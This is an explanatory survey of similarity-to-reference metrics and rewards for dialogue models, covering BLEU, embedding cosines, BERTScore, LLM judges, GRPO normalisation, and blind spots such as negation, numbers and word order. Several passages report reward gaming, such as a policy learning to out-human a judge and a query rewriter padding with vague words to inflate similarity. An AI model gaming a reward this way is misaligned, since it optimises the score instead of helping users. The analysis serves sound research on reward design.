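# Similarity to a human reply as a reward or metric in dialogue generation, and why it does not measure helpfulness

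## Replies, references and rewards

A dialogue model is a language model that writes the next turn of a conversation. To judge its replies, developers can ask people to rate them or compare them with human replies in recorded conversations. In the second method, the model answers a message without seeing the person's reply, and its answer scores higher the closer it is in meaning to that reply. This score needs no human rater. Some researchers use it to compare dialogue models, and others train models to raise it. The score often matches the quality of the reply, but it also often doesn't.

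*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. One friend asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. The friend replies, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model given the same first two lines replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Suppose a second model replies, "No, I can't stand films, let's go for a run."

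The conversation so far is the context, x. The friend's own answer is the reference, y*, and a reference-matching metric is any score that depends on how close a reply comes to one or more references. BLEU, an old metric from machine translation, counts the words and sequences of words that a reply shares with the reference. It gives the reply about the Turing film zero because that reply shares none. Comparing meanings instead of words would not raise its score much, since it accepts the invitation to the cinema and the friend refused it. The reply about the run would score well because it makes both of the friend's points. Yet both replies make sense as answers to John, who wanted to see a film and might prefer the one about Turing. The score doesn't account for his wishes, because it compares the reply with y* and doesn't use x.

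A message can have many good replies, but as *deltaBLEU* (2015) points out, natural conversations offer only one response per message. That paper proposed a version of BLEU that uses human ratings of several references. Translation researchers can ask writers for more references, but it is less clear that this would help in chat, where the right answer is a matter of taste. A reference can also come from a model. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) uses a strong "parent" model's output as the reference and rewards a weaker "child" model for coming close to it.

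An encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, represents the meaning of a word or text as an embedding, a list of numbers that a program can compare with others. Each embedding gives a direction in a space of many dimensions. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar directions, so "film" and "movie" end up close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The main training signal in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the model's output and that of the reference.

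### Metric and reward

A developer can use a similarity score as a metric, to compare finished systems, or as a reward, to train one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the scoring task is the same in both cases, since each takes in text and returns a grade. A person reads a metric and may distrust it, whereas a training algorithm acts on a reward repeatedly without anyone having to look at it.

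Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm in many recent experiments with similarity rewards. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the task was mathematics. The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. It writes several replies to the same context, a scorer grades each one, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every reply:

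advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage means a reply scored above its group's average, and a negative advantage means it scored below. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply gets the same advantage. If four replies to John score 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the best reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Training also limits the size of each step and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

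Similarity to a human reply is appealing as a reward because training requires many grades and human replies are plentiful. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, calls human rating expensive and reports that Reddit alone held about 3.2 billion dialogue turns by July 2018. One conversation can also provide several references. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) split 11,118 everyday dialogues at every turn to get 76,052 training examples, each with a human answer. They sampled 16 replies per context, so one full pass over that data would require about 1.2 million grades.

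The usual substitute for human raters is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies to predict which reply people prefer. Collecting those choices and running the model both cost money. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, object that general reward models are slow and costly because they are large, and that LLM judges (language models instructed to grade replies) are expensive, since GRPO needs several graded replies for each prompt. Their own scorer compares a reply with a reference and has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the reward model they tested it against. It still had to learn from 19,000 rated examples, whereas a plain comparison of embeddings needs no ratings.

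Suppose the score wrongly adds 0.02 to any reply that opens by repeating what the other person said. This does little harm when the score is used as a metric, because two chatbots that repeat equally often gain equally and keep their order. Now consider a GRPO group of four equally good replies to John, one of which opens with "A movie, you say". They score 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, exactly as they were when the best reply led by 0.40, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The next group will contain a few more replies that open this way, and the update will favour them again. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over many updates, but an error that always favours one kind of reply does not.

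*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same side effect of the division, which makes the advantages larger when the grades in a group vary less. It also reports a proposal to leave the division out, although this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions. The flaw would remain, but the division would no longer magnify it.

A good metric can also make a bad reward because its makers test it on one collection of texts, and training then changes the texts it has to score. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) argues that a learned reward can do well on its own test data and still be gamed, because each update changes what the policy writes and exposes new errors to exploit. Gehrmann applies Goodhart's law to this problem: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When Gandhi and colleagues used GRPO to raise a judge's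 score for similarity to the human answer, the score rose throughout training, but the replies won none of their blind comparisons with the human ones.

Researchers differ on which scores models exploit most easily when trained on them. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* raises the concern that learned metrics, with their thousands or millions of parameters, give a model more to exploit, and considers BLEU fairly robust. Gehrmann reports that word-overlap rewards led models to produce disfluent text, and that metrics of meaning reduced the problem. The two views are compatible, since a word-overlap score can have a glaring weakness even if a learned metric has more weaknesses that are harder to find.

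### Three targets

In a made-up example, a laptop owner tells a forum that the wifi has not worked since last night's update and asks what to do. Another member replies, "Same here, the update broke it for everyone. Just wait for the patch." This reply is used as the reference, even though going back to the older driver would fix the wifi.

| Reply | Similarity to the reference | Human-likeness | Helpfulness |
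|---|---|---|---|
| "The update has broken the connection for all users. It is advisable to await the patch." | High | Low | Low |
| "ugh, windows. have you tried shouting at it" | Low | High | Low |
| "1. Open Device Manager. 2. Open your network adapter's properties. 3. On the Driver tab, choose Roll Back Driver. 4. Restart." | Low | Low | High |

Similarity is how close a reply is to the one reply that a particular person happened to write. Human-likeness is how hard it is to tell a reply from one a person would have given, and many different replies are human-like, including rude and useless ones. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves what the user needs in this context. For example, numbered steps that fix a user's laptop are helpful even if nobody on a forum would believe a person wrote them.

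The gap between similarity and human-likeness also appears in experiments. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each as a separate reward for training models to simulate a particular user in chats with an assistant or in Reddit threads. For human-likeness, an LLM judge saw the user's earlier messages and two replies, the user's and the model's, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which was real. Scores above 5 earned no extra reward, because in early runs the policy had learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. For similarity, a judge graded how well the model's reply covered what the user had actually said. Both runs used GRPO and started from the same model.

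Then 360 people tried to pick out the real user's reply. In the chats, they mistook the model with the human-likeness reward for the user 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the model with the similarity reward and 49% for the starting model. On Reddit, the two trained models did about equally well, at 50% for human-likeness and 52% for similarity, both well above the starting model's 41%. Similarity training therefore made replies more human-like on Reddit, though Wang and colleagues warn that the Reddit threads were harder for people to judge. The two measures differed more clearly for GPT-5, which had no training for the task. Its long Reddit replies scored high on similarity, probably because they touched on more of the user's points, but their length lowered their human-likeness scores. The models played the user and so had nobody to help, and neither reward measured helpfulness.

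### Checking a score against people

The older check on a metric is its correlation with human ratings. People rate a set of replies, the metric scores the same replies, and a coefficient measures how well the two sets of scores agree, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for none to −1 for complete reversal. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. The replies came from two collections of conversations, with 20 contexts from each and five replies to each context. When the raters were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, so they were consistent enough to test a metric against. But the volunteers rated whether a reply was appropriate and sensible in its context, not whether it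 helped, so even a perfect correlation with their ratings would not show that a metric measures helpfulness.

Checking a metric against human ratings is easy to skip, because the metric can look convincing without it. In the same study, scores from word embeddings separated several weaker dialogue models from stronger ones, with narrow error bars, but the scores correlated weakly with human ratings in one dataset and not at all in the other.

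A metric's correlation with human judgement can be much higher across whole systems than on single replies. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* reports one set of results in which the Spearman correlation for BLEU-type metrics was 0.1 on single replies and nearly 0.5 on batches of 100, where individual errors average out. The same survey gives 0.42 per reply for a metric that learns from human ratings. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced that metric, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.954 across systems. The system-level figure is useful for choosing between finished chatbots, but GRPO grades replies one at a time, so its reward has to be reliable on single replies.

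The other test of a score is preference agreement. People see two replies to the same context and choose one, and preference agreement is the share of pairs in which the score picks the same reply. Guessing gives 50%, so a score with 65% agreement is only 15 percentage points better than chance. The practical maximum is below 100% because people disagree with one another. Gehrmann cites 73% agreement between raters on a related yes-or-no task, judging whether a summary is attributable to its article. Word overlap can do better on pairs than its results on ratings suggest. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU agreed with human judgements about as often as strong reward models did.

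Comparing pairs of replies to the same context is a better test of a reward than correlation over many contexts, since GRPO also compares replies to the same context. A correlation over many contexts can be high merely because some conversations are easy and every reply to them gets high marks. But the percentage of pairs on which a score agrees with people doesn't show what kind of errors it makes. Two scores could both agree with people 70% of the time, with one erring mostly on near-ties and the other whenever the worse reply is longer. A policy trained on the second score will learn to write long replies.

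## How similarity to a reference is computed

The oldest scores compare the words themselves. BLEU computes n-gram precision, the share of the reply's n-grams (sequences of n neighbouring words) that also occur in the reference, where each occurrence can match only once. As *BLEUBERI* sets out, BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words by a brevity penalty, because a very short reply could otherwise reach perfect precision with a few safe words. The penalty is exp(1 − r/c) when the reply's length, c, is no more than the reference's length, r, and 1 when the reply is longer. Suppose the reference is "let's do something active tonight" and the reply is "do something active". Every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the reply occurs in the reference, so both precisions are 1. The penalty is exp(1 − 5/3), about 0.51, so BLEU computed only on single words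 and pairs is also about 0.51. ROUGE-L, a metric from summarization, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. Here that series is "do something active", which is all of the reply (a precision of 1) and three fifths of the reference (a recall of 0.6). Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.75.

Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity when two sentences say the same thing in different words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example in *BERTScore*. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because the former repeats the reference's first two words.

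### Word vectors

Word vectors let different words, such as "foreign" and "imported", match partially. Methods such as Word2Vec derive a word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Each word has the same vector in every sentence. Liu and colleagues tested three ways to turn these vectors into a score for a whole reply. In the formulas below, the reference has n words with vectors r₁ to rₙ, and the reply has m words with vectors v₁ to vₘ.

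Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the cosines:

G(reference, reply) = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, vⱼ)

greedy matching = [G(reference, reply) + G(reply, reference)] / 2

The second line is needed because G depends on which text comes first. If a one-word reply appears in a long reference, that word has a perfect match in the reference, but most of the reference's words match the reply poorly.

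Embedding average gives each text a single vector by adding up its word vectors and dividing by the length of the sum:

e(text) = Σ word vectors / ‖Σ word vectors‖

embedding average = cos(e(reference), e(reply))

Vector extrema also gives each text a single vector, but it keeps only the most extreme value in each dimension. If the largest value that any word has in dimension d is max(d) and the smallest is min(d), then

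e(text) in dimension d = max(d) if max(d) > |min(d)|, and min(d) otherwise

and the score is again the cosine between the two vectors. Suppose a text has three words with the values 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5 in some dimension. They add up to 0, so this dimension contributes nothing to the embedding average, whereas vector extrema keeps the −0.8. Liu and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this choice. Common words occur in all sorts of contexts, which pulls their vectors towards zero, so the extreme values tend to come from the informative words.

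Scores on the three measures are not directly comparable. For one dialogue model's replies to Twitter messages, Liu and colleagues report averages of 0.60 for embedding average, 0.44 for greedy matching and 0.42 for vector extrema. A score of 0.5 would be below that model's average on the first measure and above it on the other two, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary replies get on the same measure.

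### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder processes the whole text at once and outputs one vector for it. Word order and context can therefore affect the result, which they cannot do when a program simply adds up fixed word vectors. The score is the cosine between the vectors a and b of the two texts:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The encoders are often small. *RLNVR* (2025) uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each post into 384 numbers. To handle many references of unequal quality, it multiplies a new post's similarity to each earlier post by a measure of the earlier post's success, and uses the highest product as the reward. A cosine of 0.80 to a post with a success score of 0.9 gives 0.72, while a cosine of 0.95 to a post with a success score of 0.5 gives only 0.475.

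### BERTScore

Representing a whole reply as one vector loses detail. BERTScore keeps a vector for every token, as greedy matching does, but takes these vectors from a language encoder such as BERT, so "run" has a different vector in "let's run" than in "a run of bad luck". It matches each token in the reference with the reply token that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then averages these similarities to get recall. Matching each reply token to the reference in the same way gives precision.

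Suppose the reference is "let's go running" and the reply is "let's run tomorrow". Treat each word as one token, with these invented cosines:

| Reference word | let's | run | tomorrow | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let's | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| go | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| running | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Best match** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | |

Recall = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.85

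Precision = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 + 0.85) = 0.80

"Run" is the best match for both "go" and "running", since several tokens can have the same match. "Tomorrow" has no counterpart in the reference, which lowers precision but does not affect recall.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. A token's weight is the negative log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "running" had a weight of 2 and the other two words 0.5 each, the recall would rise from 0.85 to 0.875, because "running", the rarest word, has a better-than-average match.

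BERTScore began as a metric for translations and image captions, but researchers now also use it as a training reward. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) includes the BERTScore F1 between a role-playing model's answer and a reference answer in its reward, and gives an empty answer 0.

### LLM judges of similarity

Instead of comparing embeddings, a developer can ask a language model to judge how close two texts are in meaning. *UniDoc* (2025) does this to train a model that answers questions about documents. Its prompt gives the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The judge writes out the correct answer as a full sentence, writes the sentence that the response implies, and then compares the two. It scores textual answers from 0.0 for no overlap to 1.0 for perfect equivalence, while numerical answers have to match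 exactly.

A chat reply may make several points, so Wang and colleagues had their similarity judge first extract the key points of the real reply. The judge also deducted marks for extra content, the wrong perspective and copying from the source.

Judge models differ in price and in the scores they give. Gandhi and colleagues trained with a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, because Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost too much. They first checked that the two models' similarity scores correlated above 0.5 on 100 samples, though scores with that level of correlation can still differ often.

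Results for an LLM judge may not hold for cosine scores. A developer can instruct a judge to require exact numbers or penalize copying, and UniDoc's judge is also given the question, whereas a cosine depends only on the two vectors. A judge can also make errors that a cosine would not, for instance because of the wording of its prompt. The run in which Gandhi and colleagues' model gained similarity but won no blind comparisons is therefore evidence about judged similarity, and a cosine reward might have done better or worse.

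### Why raw cosines need rescaling

A cosine can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but in practice the values crowd together, often near the top. Zhang and colleagues measured this for BERTScore. For each language and encoder, they made a million pairs of random sentences and averaged the scores. This average, b, became the new zero:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The web page for the software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, gives one set of English example texts an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies that b is about 0.83. This means that two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average with that encoder, leaving a range of only 0.17 between that average and a perfect match. A score of 0.85 is therefore barely higher than the average for unrelated sentences and should not be read as a strong match.

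Unrelated texts of one kind have even more in common than random sentences do. Two explanations of exam questions share a tone and a vocabulary even if one is about cells and the other about circuits. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *GRAPE*, describe the problem with a short formula. They write an item's embedding as z = μ + z̃, where μ is the average of the whole collection and z̃ is the part particular to that item. The similarity between a text with vector q and the item is then

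q · z = q · μ + q · z̃

The first term is the same for every item in the collection, so a high value says nothing about whether q fits this one.

*GRAPE* trains a model to rewrite search queries so that an image search engine finds the right picture. When the reward was the raw similarity between query and picture, the model learned to add vague words such as "real-world" and "environment", which brought the query closer to nearly every picture. Average similarity rose during training while the share of searches that put the right picture first fell. Rewarding the picture's rank instead, from 1 for first place to −1 for last, improved the searches. The equivalent in dialogue would be to check whether a reply is closer to its own reference than to the replies from other conversations.

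### Subtracting the average text

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, keep the cosine but subtract a measure of how generic the output is. They average the embeddings of random texts from their dataset and define the reward as

reward = 4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average)]

An explanation with a cosine of 0.90 to the reference and 0.70 to the average gets a score of 4 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80. The factor of 4 is there because the differences between cosines were small, and it spreads them over roughly the range from 0 to 1.

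Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. They used tutors' explanations as references and added three simpler rewards for a correct answer, the right format and some visible reasoning. In comparisons by three LLM judges, the model trained with the cosine reward reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1554. Replacing the cosine with ROUGE-L gave 1507, replacing it with an LLM judge's score gave 1481, and the baseline reached 1467. Because all the judges were language models, the result doesn't show that students would prefer the explanations. The cosine reward also didn't make the model noticeably better at answering, since accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was about 58% with the cosine, ROUGE-L or the LLM judge's score.

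The subtraction can change how outputs rank, because the cosine to the average differs from one output to the next. Another explanation might have a cosine of 0.91 to the reference and 0.80 to the average. It would be slightly closer to the reference than the first one but would score only 0.44, about half as much. Subtracting the cosine to the average should discourage the kind of vague padding that appeared in *GRAPE*.

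The formula can also score a text higher than a word-for-word copy of the reference, if the model can produce a text that is close to the reference but less typical. If the reference has a cosine of 0.75 to the average, an exact copy gets 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1.00. An output with a cosine of 0.95 to the reference and 0.65 to the average gets 4 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 1.20.

### Setting a threshold

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses a threshold, τ, instead. If s is the cosine between output and reference, then

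reward = 0 if s ≤ τ

reward = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The paper sets τ to the minimal adequacy the model reaches after a short first stage of supervised training. In translation, the average similarity at that point was 0.56. With τ = 0.56, an output with s = 0.78 gets (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.50, and an output with s = 0.50 gets 0. The idea is that differences among poor outputs are mostly noise, so training should ignore them.

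The experiments used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Tibetan–Chinese translation and, separately, on writing Tibetan headlines. An LLM judge preferred ordinary supervised training for translation, by 59.2% to 33.5%, but preferred the similarity reward for headlines, by 51.2% to 35.1%. After the translation training, the model kept more of its Chinese reading ability with the similarity reward than with supervised training.

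Two details weaken the paper's case for similarity rewards. In translation, supervised training brought the average similarity to 0.83, while the similarity reward brought it only to 0.72. Training the model to predict the references word by word therefore brought its output closer to their meaning than rewarding similarity did. The paper also attributes the model's better retention of Chinese to the reward, but the supervised run used a learning rate forty times as high and made three passes over its data instead of one. Those differences alone could have caused much of the forgetting.

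Thresholds come in other forms too. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to give partial credit for steps in an agent's failed attempt that resemble steps in a reference attempt. It adds a second threshold to decide which matches count, because repeated observations and stock phrases produce many close matches without any progress. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines a sentence cosine with checks on factual consistency and named entities, then gives a reward of +1 if the result exceeds a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. All these rules apply to similarity with a reference, whereas a relevance gate can put a threshold on how well the reply fits the context.

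### What rescaling changes under GRPO

GRPO does some rescaling of its own, since it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose similarity is the only reward, and a developer replaces every score s with a × s + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes a × mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation. The new advantage is

(a × s + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (s − mean) / standard deviation

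which is the old advantage. *GRAPE* includes this proof, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) makes the same point about multiplying a single reward by a positive number. BERTScore's rescaling is linear, so a policy trained on nothing but F1 would learn exactly the same with it as without it. A factor of 4 would make no difference either. It would matter only if the developer left out the division by the standard deviation, in which case every advantage would be four times as large.

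A threshold isn't linear. The table shows a group of four replies with τ = 0.56:

| Cosine | Advantage from the cosine, raw or linearly rescaled | Reward with the threshold | Advantage with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.27 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.50 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.51 |

The two weakest replies now get the same advantage, and the best reply stands out more. If all four cosines were above 0.56, the threshold would only rescale the rewards linearly, leaving the advantages unchanged. Every reward would be 0 if all four were below it, and the group would provide no training signal about similarity. A threshold therefore matters most early in training, when many replies still score below it.

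GRPO can turn tiny differences between cosine similarities into full-sized advantages, and linear rescaling also can't prevent this. *GRAPE* gives this as another reason to prefer ranks.

The scale matters once GRPO adds similarity to other rewards before normalizing. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a group contains two correct and two wrong replies, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.86 in each pair. If the raw cosine is added to the correctness reward, the two correct replies get advantages of 1.04 and 0.96, so similarity has little effect. If the cosine is first multiplied by 4, they get 1.15 and 0.83, a gap about four times as wide. In a sum, the factor of 4 in the Italian experiments therefore acts as a weight, although its stated purpose was to bring the reward into a convenient range. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that their unweighted sum lets rewards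 with different ranges influence the total unevenly. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for about 91% of the variance that GRPO normalizes by.

The sum also matters in the Tibetan experiments, where the total reward was 1.5 times the similarity reward, plus 1 if the output kept to one language. When every output in a group passes this language check, the extra 1 cancels and only similarity counts. An output that fails the check can still score higher than one that passes, although the paper calls the check a hard constraint. For example, an output that mixes languages and has a similarity reward of 0.9 gets 1.35 in total, while an output in one language with a similarity reward of 0.2 gets 1.30.

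*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) avoid accidental weights by normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them up. A linear rescaling of the cosine then cancels out again, so developers who want similarity to count for more have to weight it explicitly. The drawback is that separate normalization again magnifies tiny differences between cosines. A spread of 0.01 in similarity, which is negligible next to a full point for correctness in a plain sum, then counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

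## What embeddings miss about a reply

Rescaling mostly changes the gap between two replies' scores, but an encoder can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, and the reference is "No, you can't take ibuprofen with those tablets." The reply "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with those tablets" dangerously reverses this advice, but it may well get a higher cosine similarity to the reference than the correct reply "Best avoid it, the two don't mix", because it repeats most of the reference's words.

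Encoders learn word vectors from context. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are similar too. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) calls this the main problem with metrics like BERTScore.

Sentence encoders usually go through a further stage, contrastive training, on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. This training raises the cosine similarity within each pair and lowers it between texts from different pairs. Texts from different pairs are mostly about different topics, so an encoder can do well by representing the topic and gains little from representing "not". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) pointed out in *PAWS* that existing paraphrase collections lacked pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

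Researchers test encoders against human ratings, which also give credit for a shared topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the scale of a standard benchmark, converted to 0–1. Two sentences get 0 if their topics differ, 0.2 if they share only a topic, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. A statement and its denial can therefore get a fairly high rating.

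### Negation

Cao took sentence pairs from this benchmark and used a program to negate the first sentence of each. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96. One encoder gave the pair a cosine of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders in this example scored the negation higher than the second sentence, and the ninth scored them equally. Across pairs that people had rated above 0.8, the negation scored higher about 23% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it scored higher 52% of the time.

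These results don't prove that encoders ignore negation, because the negated sentence also shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tried to separate the two effects. He first examined a working software check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because in one set of rewrites a faithful one outscored a harmful one only 27% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

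Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two best encoders now scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. So some encoders do represent the reversal, but in ordinary writing shared words affect the score more. His test sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, all labelled by one person.

A dialogue model generates its reply without access to the reference, so the two will rarely differ by only one word. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, as the ibuprofen example shows, because the question supplies most of the words for both answers.

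BERTScore has the same weakness. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for editing a text, most of which damage it in one specific way, and tested 25 metrics on the results. Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of edit changed the meaning, and these penalties were compared with the fall in each metric's score. If people take off 0.8 for an added "not" and a metric's score falls by 0.1, the metric's penalty is 0.7 too small. BERTScore's penalties were far too small for negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes another test in which researchers added more and more errors to a text. Metric scores fell for other kinds of error but stayed relatively high for negations.

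### Swapped roles

"Ann owes Ben ten pounds" and "Ben owes Ann ten pounds" contain the same words. With fixed word vectors, embedding average, greedy matching and vector extrema all give this pair the maximum score of 1 because they ignore word order. "You owe me" and "I owe you" would score slightly below 1, but only because "me" and "I" are different words.

Sentence encoders make limited use of word order. PAWS contains 108,463 pairs with high word overlap. Some are paraphrases and others are not, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The best models of 2019 classified fewer than 40% of these pairs correctly after training on older data, and 85% once their training included such pairs. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested current encoders on a later version of this set, selecting pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had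 equal word overlap. The AUC, which is the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, was between 0.55 and 0.65 for most encoders and 0.70 for the best, where guessing gives 0.5.

Larger language models don't automatically avoid the problem. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of sentences in four of them. Sentences with similar syntax had similar representations whether or not the same person performed the action, whereas people's similarity judgements depended on who performed it. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, did track who did what, so the models contain this information, but it has little influence on overall similarity.

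Changing the word order of a phrase often preserves its meaning, but not always. "A red cube and a blue ball" means the same as "a blue ball and a red cube", so the two should have similar vectors. "A blue cube and a red ball" uses the same words but describes different objects, so its vector should not be similar. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), which studies the text encoders of image–text models, points out that any encoder that ignores word order must treat both changes alike.

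### Numbers and names

If the reference is "Your train leaves at 9.14", the reply "Your train leaves at 9.41" is almost a copy, but someone who follows it will miss the train. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 for two sentences about a company's revenue, one with a 2% increase and the other with 20%. BERTScore also rated "Revenue increased by 4%" closer to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than to the one with 3.56% (0.964). It splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" matches "40" well because the two tokens look alike.

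BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed numbers in financial sentences, BERTScore rated the smallest change closer to the original than the largest in 92% of cases. With systematic edits, such as an extra decimal or a tenfold change, the figure was 83%. A version of BERT with further training on financial text did about as well. Accuracy fell to 48% when the test compared systematic edits in two different sentences, but that result is harder to interpret because the test ranks changes by absolute size. Going from 2 to 4 counts as a smaller change than going from 1,000 to 1,010.

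Sentence encoders also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers, here "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the same sentence with 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54% of the time. Those built from large language models averaged 56% and the smaller ones 51%. Results were best for numbers such as 0.5 and no better than guessing for four-digit integers. This task is harder than comparing a reply with a reference, because the encoder must represent that 20 is more than 15, not just that 20 and 5 differ.

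A wrong name can do as much harm as a wrong number. Sai and colleagues' example replaces "Cameron is the director of Titanic" with "Kate is the director of Titanic". *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that an automated search for harmful edits found one that even raised BERTScore, by 0.28%, when it changed "seven" coworkers to "eight". A correct reply can also lose marks for using different units. In their original paper on BERTScore, Zhang and colleagues note that it failed to match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres".

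### One false claim in a long reply

Errors like these have less effect on the score in longer replies. Many encoders get a text's vector by averaging its token vectors, which is called mean pooling. If a text has n tokens and one token's vector changes from v to v′, then

new average = old average + (v′ − v) / n

When a reply's embedding is the average of its token vectors, changing one word has less effect the longer the reply is, although the neighbouring vectors also change a little because they depend on context. BERTScore's precision is also an average over tokens. A wrong word whose best match is 0.5 instead of 1 lowers precision by 0.05 in a ten-token reply and by 0.005 in a hundred-token reply. A hundred-word answer about a medicine can therefore lose less for stating a fatal dose than for rewording a harmless sentence.

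*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them gave a higher cosine, 0.98.

### Tone

"I'm afraid the refund takes ten days" and "Tough luck, the refund takes ten days" give the same information, but only the first is suitable for a customer. The available tests cover sentiment in translation, a related but narrower problem. In the 2021 paper on sentiment transfer, a translation has "anger" where the reference has "happiness", and its BERTScore is 0.85. That score is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated English sentences can score nearly as high before rescaling.

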